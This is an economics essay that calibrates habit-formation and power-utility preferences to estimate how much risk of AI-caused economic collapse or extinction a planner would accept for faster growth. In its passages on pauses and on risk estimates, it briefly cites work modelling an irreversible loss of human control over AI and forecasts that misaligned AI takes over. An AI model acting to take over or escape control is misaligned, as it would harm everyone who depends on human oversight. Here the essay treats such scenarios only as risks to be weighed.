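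The 2008 paper estimates that consumption falls by 17.6 per cent once every fifty years if dividends equal consumption. With two more realistic models of dividends, the estimates are 13.5 per cent every 64 years and 15 per cent every 36 years. Share prices fall much more than consumption in these disasters, by between 36 and 56 per cent, because a smaller surplus also makes people less willing to hold shares. When dividends equal consumption, the equity premium is 6.04 per cent, close to the data, and the average local curvature is much lower than in either of the earlier habit models. Curvature should be lower in a joint calibration, because disasters account for part of the premium that habit alone had to explain.

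The model fits well but not perfectly. It underprices all the options, and a statistical test rejects it at the 1 per cent level. The paper attributes this mainly to unusually volatile share prices during the dot-com boom and bust, which fell within the sample. The estimated frequency and size of disasters also have large standard errors.

Christoffersen and colleagues also test the model on corporate bonds, using the extra yield on Baa bonds, which have a moderate risk of default, over Aaa bonds, the safest. They assume that defaults happen during disasters and that bondholders lose more of their money when consumption does badly. For five-year bonds, the model predicts an average difference of 1.07 percentage points, compared with 0.89 in the data. Holding both the habit and the loss rate constant reduces the predicted difference to 0.23, and letting only the habit vary gives 0.50. If they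 remove the disasters instead, the predicted difference is less than a fifth of the observed one. They did not use bond or option prices to choose the parameters, which makes this result more impressive than a fit to share prices alone.

A model without habit can still explain option prices. Seo and Wachter's uses a γ of 3, recursive preferences and a chance of disaster that varies over time. In their data, three-month options that pay out after any fall in share prices have an implied volatility of 21 per cent. Their model gives 20 per cent, but only 11 per cent if the chance of disaster is constant. Option prices are therefore useful for ruling out particular combinations of habit and disaster, but they do not establish that people have a habit.

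### Milder shocks instead of disasters

Another way to keep prices finite is to leave the habit strong and make the shocks less extreme. Bekaert and Engstrom (2017), in *Asset Return Dynamics Under Habits and Bad-Environment Good-Environment Fundamentals*, add two kinds of shock to Campbell and Cochrane's model. Good shocks are occasionally very large and positive, and bad shocks are occasionally very large and negative. The spread of the bad shocks changes over time, so in some periods a deep recession is much more likely than in others.

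The bad shocks are still far smaller than Barro's disasters. The 2015 working-paper version uses American consumption from 1958 to 2013, and in the worst quarter of that sample consumption shrank at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent. In the model, the chance of a worse fall in any quarter is 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent if shocks were normally distributed. A quarter in which consumption shrinks at an annual rate of 13.5 per cent, or a little over 3 per cent in three months, is about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid strike in a given year.

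Shocks this small don't require a weaker habit. Bekaert and Engstrom's surplus is larger than Campbell and Cochrane's, at about 22 per cent of consumption, but their γ is 11.4, so the average local curvature is about 55. The predicted equity premium is slightly above the 5.2 per cent in their data. In their model, recessions also become more likely when options are expensive, a link between option prices and consumption that Campbell and Cochrane's model can't produce. The model underestimates the premium investors pay to insure against volatile share prices, predicting 0.7 per cent compared with 2 per cent in the data.

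Even mild shocks can make the bond price infinite if their tail is too thick. Bekaert and Engstrom's formula for the safe rate contains the term ln(1 − A), where A is the response of log marginal utility to one unit of the bad shock. As A approaches 1, the safe rate falls without limit. The maximum habit strength the model allows therefore depends on the shape of the tail as well as on how often bad shocks happen.

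These preferences would be a poor choice for valuing an AI collapse. Under the left-limit rule, a sudden one-third fall from Bekaert and Engstrom's steady state would multiply marginal utility by more than a billion. A γ of 11.4 would also make gradual growth nearly worthless after a few decades. The model fits markets because its consumers never face a collapse like the one the planner is worried about.

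### Weakening the habit until the prices fit

For the AI decision, it makes sense to calibrate the disasters first, as Christoffersen and colleagues did, because the frequency and depth of past wars and depressions are at least partly observable and the surplus ratio is not. This step must use historical disasters rather than the AI collapse, because the share prices in the data reflect what twentieth-century investors feared, which did not include AI.

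The next step is to weaken the habit until the predicted equity premium matches the data. γ can stay at 2, since it determines the value of gradual growth. But the original formula S̄ = σ√(γ/(1 − φ)) leaves no freedom to choose the steady-state surplus once σ, γ and φ are fixed. Campbell and Cochrane also had a version with one more constant, here called h, which Bekaert and Engstrom restate:

S̄ = σ√(γ/(1 − φ − h/γ)).

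A higher h makes the surplus larger and the habit weaker. Before allowing for disasters, it also makes the safe rate change by h × (s̄ − s) when the surplus moves. The last step is to choose β to get the average safe rate right, and to check that the rate does not swing too much.

The table shows the results of this procedure for an equity premium of about 6.2 per cent and a safe rate of 0.94 per cent. The calculations are new and approximate. They treat shares as a claim to consumption and disasters as sudden and permanent, apply the left-limit rule, and hold λ at its steady-state value when pricing shares.

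| Historical disasters assumed | Local curvature that remains | Habit as a share of consumption | β | Volatility of share returns in normal times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1999 calibration) | 35 | 94% | 0.90 | 8% |
| 15% fall, 2% a year | About 10 | 80% | 0.94 | 10% |
| One-third fall, 0.85% a year | About 5.7 | 65% | 0.95 | 5% |
| One-third fall, 1.7% a year | About 4.5 | 56% | 0.94 | 4% |

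The first row shows the published calibration in Wachter's accurate solution, which gives a premium of only 3.9 per cent. In the last row, a one-third fall in consumption cuts share prices by about two thirds. If shares lost only a third of their value, a local curvature of about 6 would be needed. The disaster's depth matters more than its frequency. Halving the chance of a one-third fall raises the remaining curvature by only about a quarter, because marginal utility rises so steeply with curvature when the fall is deep.

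The safe rate in the last row passes the test that the original calibration failed. It barely moves after a 2 per cent shortfall in consumption, because people's wish to borrow raises it by about 0.6 percentage points and their greater fear of a disaster lowers it by about 0.4.

The choice of jump rule also matters much less when the habit is weak. Under the continuous-limit rule, with the habit adjusted to fit the same premium, the remaining curvature is about 3.8 instead of 4.5. In either case, a sudden one-third fall makes disutility about 2.5 times normal, compared with 1,230 times in the 1999 calibration under the left-limit rule.

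With a weaker habit, the model no longer explains why share prices are so volatile. In the last row, share returns have a standard deviation of only 4 per cent in normal times, compared with 15.7 per cent in the postwar data. A chance of disaster that varies over time could supply the missing volatility, as in Wachter's model, but a planner would then have to decide how fearful investors were on average.

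Campbell and Cochrane inferred a curvature of 35 by assuming that investors never expected a deep fall in consumption. If investors did expect one, the high return they demand on shares is evidence of much weaker risk aversion, and a planner should not use 35 to value a collapse. Someone who cares most about explaining volatility might still keep the strong habit and leave out disasters, which is reasonable for studying ordinary recessions.

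## Valuing the AI gamble without a habit

Without the habit, preferences reduce to power utility with γ = 2. The break-even probabilities under power utility are the baseline for judging what a habit adds. They are also the easiest to compare with published work on AI, because Jones used the same preferences to study extinction.

### How much extinction risk Jones's planner accepts

Jones builds two models. In the first, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors stay at the new level of consumption for ever. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

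δ × v(C) < g,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v(C) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra consumption. The planner therefore stops when v(C) reaches g/δ.

American regulators value a life at about $10 million. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. Jones adds a constant to power utility so that v equals 6 at today's consumption. With log utility and today's consumption set to 1, v(C) = 6 + log C. If δ is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so the planner keeps going until v reaches 10, when log C has risen by 4 and consumption is 55 times today's level. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 33 per cent.

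This tolerance is sensitive to δ. If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5, which is below the current value of 6, so the planner never turns the AI on. Jones says he made up both values of δ for illustration.

With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7C − 1, which rises much faster with consumption. It reaches 10 when people are 57 per cent richer, so with a δ of 1 per cent the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4 per cent chance of extinction. With γ = 3, she stops after about two and a half years and accepts a 2 per cent chance.

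In the second model, the planner decides once whether to accept the AI, as in the running example. Growth is 2 per cent a year without the AI, and extinction, if it happens, is immediate. The table gives the highest chance of extinction she would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
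| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The ceiling on utility explains why the planner is so cautious at γ = 2. Once she adds Jones's constant, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Ordinary growth would already bring people closer to that ceiling, so even infinite consumption would raise the total value of the future by only about 8 per cent, while extinction would destroy all of it. Under log utility there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1.

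Poorer people are further from the ceiling on utility, so they have more to gain from growth. In the same model with γ = 2, a society with half of America's consumption would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction for 10 per cent growth, about twice the risk America would accept.

The ceiling on utility from consumption does not limit the gain from longer lives. Jones supposes that successful AI might cure enough diseases to halve the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. At a given level of consumption, this raises the discounted value of the future by a third, far more than infinite consumption does. The planner is then weighing a risk to lives against longer lives, and her cutoff at γ = 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent.

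Part of this increase arises because Jones assumes a constant birth rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster, which his planner counts as a benefit. In another of his examples, the number of births is fixed and the future isn't discounted, and doubling life expectancy justifies up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who cares about the people alive now but not about having more people in future might accept only a much smaller risk.

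### Replacing extinction with a collapse

The same method gives p* for the running example's collapse. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of ρ, the discounted total of utility on a path that starts at consumption C and grows at rate g is

V = −1/[C × (ρ + g)].

A β of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of 11.65 per cent. The total is then −7.38 with normal growth, −4.62 with fast growth and −11.08 after a one-third collapse. Faster growth therefore raises the total by 2.77, and the gap between fast growth and the collapse is 6.46, so p* is 2.77/6.46, or 43 per cent. For a 10 per cent fall, p* is 77 per cent.

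The next table gives p* for other values of γ and for Jones's discount rate of 2 per cent. The extinction rows use his value of life and the running example's growth rates. All the figures are new calculations.

| Bad outcome | Discounting | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fall | β = 0.89 | 87% | 77% | 61% |
| 10% fall | 2% a year | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| One-third fall | β = 0.89 | 63% | 43% | 20% |
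| One-third fall | 2% a year | 91% | 57% | 24% |
| Extinction | β = 0.89 | 10% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Extinction | 2% a year | 37% | 5.1% | 1.0% |

At γ = 2, the planner refuses faster AI growth if it carries a 6 per cent chance of extinction, but accepts it if it carries a 40 per cent chance of permanently losing a third of everyone's consumption. Her attitude to risk is the same in both cases, but the size of the loss differs. With a β of 0.89, the gain from faster growth is worth 2.8 years of today's consumption, while the loss is 3.7 years for a one-third collapse and 53 years for extinction. She accepts the gamble when the odds of failure are lower than the ratio of gain to loss, which is about 3 to 4 for the collapse and 1 to 19 for extinction.

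A lower discount rate makes her more willing to risk a collapse because the benefits of growth build up over decades. At 2 per cent, the gain is worth 17 years of consumption, while the loss from a one-third collapse is 13 years. The loss from extinction also rises, to 324 years, in almost the same proportion as the gain, so the highest extinction risk she will accept hardly changes.

The ceiling also limits her tolerance of a collapse, but much less. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption if the gamble succeeds, p* equals the share of consumption that would survive the collapse, whatever the discount rate. She would therefore accept up to a 67 per cent chance of a one-third fall in consumption.

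An AI that could cause a collapse might also be able to cause extinction, and even a small chance of extinction makes her much less willing to risk a collapse. If the AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, the highest chance of a one-third collapse that she would accept falls from 43 to 26 per cent with a β of 0.89, and from 57 to 35 per cent at Jones's discount rate.

Comparisons between collapse and extinction also become unreliable when the collapse is very deep. With Jones's constant and γ = 2, his formula gives a year of life zero value at one seventh of today's American consumption, or about $5,700. Hundreds of millions of people live on less than that, and there is no reason to think their lives are worthless to them. The formula is meant for changes around American living standards, and a one-third fall is well within the range where it makes sense.

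### When a collapse also costs lives

If a collapse kills people, through hunger, violence or failing hospitals, the value of life no longer cancels out of p*. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare costs of catastrophes*, show how to express lost lives as an equivalent loss of consumption, so that disasters that kill people can be compared with those that make them poorer. They find that people would give up 10 per cent or more of consumption every year to avoid major pandemics. The risk of pandemics also makes people willing to pay significantly more to reduce the risk to consumption.

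With Jones's value of life and discount rate, the immediate death of 1 per cent of the population is roughly as bad as a permanent 11 per cent fall in everyone's consumption. The table adds deaths to the one-third collapse.

| Share of people killed in a one-third collapse | p* at γ = 2, discount rate 2% |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 28% |

A β of 0.89, fitted to Treasury bills, would be a poor choice for this calculation because it would lead the planner to give deaths far too little weight. It makes a life worth about 53 years of consumption, or $2.1 million, which is about a fifth of the figure American regulators use. A discount rate of 2 per cent gives $13 million.

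The value of life also drives Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, which takes the development of AI as given and asks how much of GDP should go towards making it safer. Jones again uses power utility with γ = 2. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × value of remaining life,

where η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is now the total chance of extinction, and remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. In his main case, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that half. Society should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent.

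This result depends heavily on how well the spending works, which Jones has no data on and lists as an open question. When he drew the uncertain quantities at random 10 million times, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of the draws. The argument does not rely on special concern for distant generations, since his main case ignores them. Shulman and Thornley likewise conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

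The same reasoning supports spending far less to avoid a collapse in which nobody dies. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of a permanent one-third fall in consumption would be worth about $7,000 at γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 per cent.

### A collapse for most people while output grows

Consumption could also collapse for most people without any fall in total output. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the share that goes to a typical household. The household's consumption falls by a quarter, and the owners of private AI companies receive the rest of the total. The household has power utility with γ = 4 and β = 0.96. Investors buy shares in listed AI companies as partial insurance, because those companies do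 well when the household does badly. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough is 1 per cent, AI shares cost about 27 times their dividends, twice the ratio for other shares.

For the running example, a permanent 25 per cent fall in consumption gives a p* of 53 per cent at γ = 2 and 30 per cent at Chen's γ = 4, with β = 0.89 in both cases. But the remedy differs from the one for a fall in output, because the government could tax the winners. In one of Chen's examples, output rises tenfold while the household's consumption halves. A 30 per cent tax on the owners would leave the household with three and a half times its original consumption, even with much of the revenue wasted.

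AI agents wrote almost all of the text, and Chen's preface warns that one of the paper's main results is wrong as stated. The result is that a sufficiently risk-averse household would block AI even when the total gains exceed the losses, but Chen says this holds only without extinction risk. The paper also gives extinction a utility of zero. Power utility is always negative when γ is above 1, so in that part of the model extinction is better than any level of consumption, a problem that Jones's constant is meant to avoid.

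### Slowing down instead of refusing

The break-even probability assumes that the planner makes one permanent decision now. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who can learn about a technology both by expanding its use and by waiting. Society's payoff rises with the technology's scale if the technology is safe and falls if it is dangerous, and later payoffs are discounted. They don't specify a utility function for consumption. The company developing the technology may know more than the regulator and may care less about the harm. Assuming that expansion can't be reversed, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives.

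The chance to learn makes immediate acceptance less attractive. Suppose a five-year pause would reveal for certain whether the AI would cause a one-third collapse, and the planner could then use it only if it were safe. At γ = 2 and a β of 0.89, she would accept at once only if the chance of collapse were below 27 per cent, compared with 43 per cent if she could not wait to learn. At a 2 per cent discount rate, the limit drops from 57 to 19 per cent, because a patient planner loses less by waiting. A real pause would teach her less, so the correct limit in each case lies between the two figures.

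Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a pause could achieve if developers spent it on safety research. The catastrophe he considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He values AI services to customers by their square root, which amounts to power utility with a γ of 0.5, and discounts them at 3 per cent a year. He reports the risk of catastrophe separately, without converting it into a loss of utility.

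In Gan's calibrated scenario, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If a lab did only safety research for a year and then followed its original development schedule a year late, the chance would fall to 8 per cent. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. This assumes that safety research is about 70 per cent as productive as in his main calibration, and he stresses that nobody has measured its productivity. Gan does not estimate the value of avoiding catastrophe, so a planner would still need something like Jones's value of life, or an estimate of how loss of control would affect consumption, to decide whether the pause was worth it.

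Competing developers may take risks that a planner would refuse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two developers and treats ruin as a cost in money that both would bear. A developer who holds back suffers the same ruin if its rival's AI fails, so the cost cancels out when each decides whether to go first. A larger potential catastrophe therefore does not slow the race. This result holds only if the race is already under way and the winner takes nearly everything. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who modelled the choice before a race begins, found that developers could keep to a safe agreement if the cost of failure was greater than the advantage of being first.

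### Current estimates of growth and risk

The running example's growth rate of 10 per cent is far above what many economists expect soon. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it quite possible that growth will speed up, but argues that tasks AI can't yet do, which he calls weak links, will hold it back. An August blog post, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), draws the same lesson from the published essay, even assuming that AI keeps improving very rapidly.

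Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the history of automation to estimate how much weak links matter, and warn that their numbers are preliminary. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they project that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Many AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years. Coey attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

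An extra 4 per cent of output by 2040 means growth of about 2.17 per cent a year instead of 1.89. The table shows how p* at γ = 2 depends on the growth rate, assuming the rate lasts for ever.

| Growth if the AI succeeds | One-third fall, β = 0.89 | One-third fall, 2% a year | 10% fall, β = 0.89 | 10% fall, 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.17% | 4% | 12% | 15% | 38% |
| 3% | 13% | 31% | 41% | 67% |
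| 5% | 27% | 47% | 63% | 80% |
| 10% | 43% | 57% | 77% | 86% |

The planner therefore tolerates the risk of collapse largely because of the assumed 10 per cent growth. If AI adds only as much growth as Jones and Tonetti project, she should refuse even a 5 per cent chance of a one-third fall when β is 0.89. Because of weak links, the danger may also arrive before the growth. As Jones points out, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system, long before AI can do enough other tasks to transform growth.

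Estimates of the danger vary even more, and none is specifically for a collapse that humanity survives. Jones cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Gan takes his 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and also cites Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate of a 25 per cent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Some of these scenarios might leave people alive but poorer, though the estimates don't show how often. Chen considers a survivable loss and assumes, for illustration, a yearly chance of 0.1 to 1 per cent, or about 1 to 10 per cent over a decade.

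If the chance of a one-third collapse in consumption were also between 5 and 10 per cent, a planner with γ = 2 would easily accept it in exchange for 10 per cent growth, but the same chance of extinction would be at or above the highest she would accept.

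## Valuing the same gamble with a habit

Under power utility with γ = 2, the planner accepts 10 per cent growth even if it carries a 40 per cent chance of permanently losing a third of everyone's consumption. With Campbell and Cochrane's published habit, she refuses if that chance exceeds about 0.2 per cent. Under the continuous-limit rule, she refuses at practically any chance.

These figures are new calculations from the published utility function and habit rule.

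### The assumptions

The planner has the 1999 preferences, with γ = 2 and β = 0.89. She starts in the steady state and faces the running example's gamble. She adds up utility, −1/(C × S), along each path as the habit changes. Nobody dies in the collapse, and the calculation leaves out ordinary ups and downs in consumption.

In the main results, the habit rule's reference growth rate, g, rises to 10 per cent if the AI succeeds, so people get used to fast growth and S stays at 0.057. After a collapse, g is 1.89 per cent.

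### From the first day of the collapse to p*

With S constant, the habit multiplies disutility by the same number on the normal and successful paths. The discounted totals, measured in years of today's disutility, are therefore the same as under power utility. They are 7.38 with normal growth and 4.62 with fast growth, so success is worth 2.77 years.

The habit changes only the value of the collapse. Let D be the amount by which log surplus falls on the first day, and b the fraction of consumption lost. After t years, D × 0.87^t of the drop remains, and disutility relative to the normal path is

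exp(D × 0.87^t) / (1 − b).

The next table follows disutility over time, with the normal path at each date equal to 1.

| Years after the collapse | 10% fall, left limit | 10% fall, continuous limit | One-third fall, left limit | One-third fall, continuous limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 33 | 1,230 | 7 × 10¹³ |
| 1 | 5.1 | 21 | 510 | 1 × 10¹² |
| 5 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 42 | 10 million |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 3,700 |
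| 20 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Long run | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the long run, only the loss under power utility remains. Almost all the extra harm from habit comes early. For the one-third fall in consumption under the left-limit rule, the first year accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the discounted total, and the first two years for about 80 per cent.

Discounting and adding up the first column gives 21.96 years of today's disutility. The break-even probability for a 10 per cent fall is therefore

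p* = (7.38 − 4.62) / (21.96 − 4.62) = 16 per cent.

For the one-third fall, the total is about 1,320 years, and p* is 0.21 per cent, or 1 in 475. The table gives the other cases, including those where the reference growth rate stays at 1.89 per cent after the AI succeeds.

| Sudden fall | Preferences | β = 0.89, g adjusts | β = 0.89, g stays | 2% a year, g adjusts | 2% a year, g stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
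| 10% | Power utility | 77% | 77% | 86% | 86% |
| 10% | Habit, left limit | 16% | 24% | 44% | 48% |
| 10% | Habit, continuous limit | 4% | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| One third | Power utility | 43% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| One third | Habit, left limit | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| One third | Habit, continuous limit | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

"About 0" means roughly one in a trillion or less.

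A lower discount rate helps the case for AI more than it did under power utility. The gain from faster growth rises sixfold, from 2.8 to 17 years of today's disutility, because it builds up over decades. The loss from a one-third fall rises by only 15 per cent under the left-limit rule, because most of it comes in the first two years. A patient planner therefore accepts about five times as much risk of such a fall as an impatient one, but that risk is still only about 1 per cent.

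These figures are slightly too high because they leave out ordinary fluctuations. After a collapse, people are so close to their habit that each ordinary bad year hurts much more than usual, and expected disutility takes longer to fall. An approximate correction lowers p* under the left-limit rule from 16 to about 14 per cent for the 10 per cent fall, and from 0.21 to about 0.15 per cent for the one-third fall.

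### The ceiling on the gains

If the AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, disutility would drop to zero and the gain would be the whole 7.38 years. Under power utility, the planner would then accept up to a 90 per cent chance of the 10 per cent fall, or up to a 67 per cent chance of the one-third fall. With the habit and the left-limit rule, those limits drop to 34 per cent and 0.6 per cent, so no rate of growth would make her accept a 1 per cent chance of losing a third of consumption.

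If g stays at 1.89 per cent, fast growth also brings a one-time rise in S, to at most 1.65 times its normal value. This raises the gain from 2.77 to about 4.5 years, which is why p* is about 50 per cent higher in the second column of results than in the first.

Keeping g fixed gives odd results even for small changes in growth. The extra growth that Jones and Tonetti project, about 0.28 percentage points a year, would eventually raise the surplus by 27 per cent if g did not adjust. That would reduce disutility as much as 12 years of ordinary growth does. Letting g adjust avoids this, and the remaining calculations do so unless otherwise stated.

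### A weaker habit

In the joint calibration with historical disasters, the local curvature is between about 4.5 and 10, instead of 35. The table keeps β at 0.89 and changes only the strength of the habit.

| Steady-state curvature | Habit as a share of consumption | 10% fall, left limit | 10% fall, continuous limit | One-third fall, left limit | One-third fall, continuous limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
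| 35 | 94% | 16% | 4% | 0.2% | About 0 |
| 10 | 80% | 50% | 45% | 12% | 3% |
| 5 | 60% | 65% | 63% | 26% | 20% |
| 2 (power utility) | No habit | 77% | 77% | 43% | 43% |

With a curvature of 5, the planner is about twice as cautious as under power utility, instead of 200 times. The choice of jump rule also matters much less. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the figures in that row for a one-third fall are 48 and 42 per cent, compared with 57 per cent under power utility.

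The joint calibration also changes β. If historical disasters cut consumption by one-third and have a yearly chance of 1.7 per cent, the habit that fits the equity premium has a curvature of about 4.5, and the matching β is 0.94. Under the left-limit rule, p* is 38 per cent for a one-third AI collapse and 75 per cent for a 10 per cent collapse. Power utility with the same β gives 50 and 82 per cent.

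These are the most defensible habit results for a large collapse, because the same preferences do not imply absurd bond prices when combined with the disasters in the historical record. The results still depend on an approximate calibration.

A lower γ also avoids the extreme figures, and it leaves the habit strong. In the version that Campbell and Cochrane fitted to data from the late nineteenth century onwards, γ is about 0.7. With the volatility in those data and φ still at 0.87, the habit is 93 per cent of consumption, almost as high as in the postwar version. But utility is now (C − X)^0.3/0.3, which is zero when consumption equals the habit, rather than minus infinity as it is with γ = 2. This limits how much utility a collapse can take away.

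| Sudden fall, γ = 0.7, β = 0.89 | Power utility | Habit, left limit | Habit, continuous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 61% | 51% |
| One third | 71% | 36% | 26% |

Even if a collapse left people exactly at their habit for ever, p* would be 22 per cent, so a habit of more than 90 per cent of consumption is not enough on its own to make the planner refuse almost any risk of a one-third fall. She refuses because γ is above 1, which makes utility fall without bound as consumption approaches the habit.

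The drawback of a γ of 0.7 is that it removes the ceiling on utility from growth, a ceiling that Jones regards as an important reason for caution about AI. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, 10 per cent growth for ever would be infinitely valuable, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain failure. No γ that Campbell and Cochrane use limits both the gains and the losses.

### Deciding in a slump or a boom

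With a habit, p* depends on how well the economy has done lately. The next table shows p* for the same gamble from three starting values of S, using the published habit and β = 0.89. The recession is the 2 per cent shortfall in consumption from the earlier worked example. In the boom, S is 0.080.

| Situation when the planner decides | Surplus ratio S | 10% fall, left limit | 10% fall, continuous limit | One-third fall, left limit |
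|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a recession | 0.041 | 9% | 2% | 0.03% |
| Steady state | 0.057 | 16% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Boom | 0.080 | 34% | 10% | 3% |

In the boom, the planner accepts about 100 times as much risk of a one-third fall in consumption as just after the recession, although consumption differs by only a few per cent between the two. Under power utility, the three rows would be identical.

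This is almost the reverse of Jones's result that poorer societies should accept more risk because they have more to gain. A society in recession is closer to its habit and has more to lose. In the habit model, wealth does not affect p* for a collapse, so a rich country and a poor one with the same S would make the same choice.

A planner in a slump would therefore do better to wait, because her risk tolerance will recover as the surplus of consumption over habit does. But it is hard to see why a permanent decision about AI should depend on whether last year's consumption was 2 per cent above or below expectations. It depends on this because the model gives the planner the attitude to risk that people have in a particular year, even though most of the consequences lie decades ahead.

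### A collapse after ten years of fast growth

An AI might work well for years before it fails. Suppose consumption grows by 10 per cent a year for ten years. With probability p, it then falls by a third and grows at 1.89 per cent a year afterwards; otherwise, fast growth continues.

After ten good years, consumption is 2.7 times today's level. A one-third fall takes it to 1.8 times, which is still 50 per cent more than the 1.2 times people would have had without the AI. Under power utility, the planner accepts the gamble even if failure is certain, because people are richer at every date than they would have been without the AI.

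With the habit, she may refuse. The answer depends on both g and the jump rule.

| One-third fall after ten years | Left limit | Continuous limit |
|---|---|---|
| g rises to 10%, then returns to 1.89% | 1.8% | About 0 |
| g stays at 1.89% | Any risk is acceptable | 1 in 200 million |

If g adjusts, S is at its normal value when the collapse comes, and the fall is as painful, relative to consumption, as it would be today. The planner refuses to accept a 2 per cent risk of collapse in exchange for becoming 50 per cent richer than she would have been, because people would be used to having more by then. A later collapse makes the gamble a little more attractive, since she discounts the collapse and enjoys the good years first.

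If g does not adjust, ten years of positive surprises raise S to 0.093 and lower the sensitivity λ from 16.5 to about 0.85. The left-limit rule applies this low value to the whole fall in consumption. A one-third fall then makes disutility 2.1 times as large as the day before, not much more than the 1.5 times under power utility. So the planner accepts the gamble even if failure is certain.

The continuous-limit rule lets λ rise during the fall, and the protection quickly disappears, with disutility rising about 40-billionfold. For a 10 per cent fall, disutility rises fivefold under the same rule, which isn't enough to outweigh ten good years, so the planner would accept that risk at any probability.

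The top row reflects the recognisable idea that people who lose a standard of living can suffer even if they are still better off than their parents were. But the calculation makes this suffering so large that it outweighs a decade of growth and permanently higher consumption. It also assumes that nobody takes comfort from remembering how they used to live, since habits in this model fall as well as rise with consumption.

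### Comparing collapse with extinction

To compare a collapse with extinction, the planner needs a constant like Jones's, which makes a year of life worth six years of consumption. With a habit, the planner can convert money into utility in two ways, and they give very different constants.

The first uses the marginal utility of one person whose consumption rises while everyone else's, and therefore the habit, stays the same. This matches how the value of life is estimated, which is from what individuals accept or pay for small changes in their own risk of death. At the steady state, an individual's marginal utility is 1/(C²S²). A year of life worth six years of consumption then has a utility 105 times the size of today's disutility, and the constant is 106 times that size.

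The second uses the gain in utility when everyone's consumption rises and the habit keeps pace. An extra unit of consumption is then worth only 5.7 per cent as much as it is to the individual, and the constant is 7, as in Jones's model with γ = 2.

The constant determines how far consumption can suddenly fall before a year of life scores below not living.

| Preferences | Conversion of money into utility | Fall at which a year scores zero, left limit | Fall at which a year scores zero, continuous limit | Highest acceptable extinction risk, β = 0.89 |
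|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published habit | Individual, habit fixed | 23% | 12% | 0.3% |
| Published habit | Everyone, habit keeps pace | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Habit with curvature 5 | Individual, habit fixed | 67% | 50% | 2% |
| Power utility | The two are the same | 86% | 86% | 5% |

The thresholds apply to the time just after the fall. With the individual conversion and the left-limit rule, life after a one-third collapse is valued below zero for a little over three years.

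The tolerance of extinction also falls, from 5 to 0.3 per cent, if the planner uses the individual conversion, for a reason unrelated to collapses. Individuals value money highly because it lifts them above a habit that everyone shares, and the figure of six years is measured in that money. When the whole society gets richer, the habit rises too and most of the benefit disappears. Life is then worth far more relative to economic growth than the usual figures imply. If habits are anything like this strong, this is a reason to be more careful about extinction, and it doesn't depend on either jump rule.

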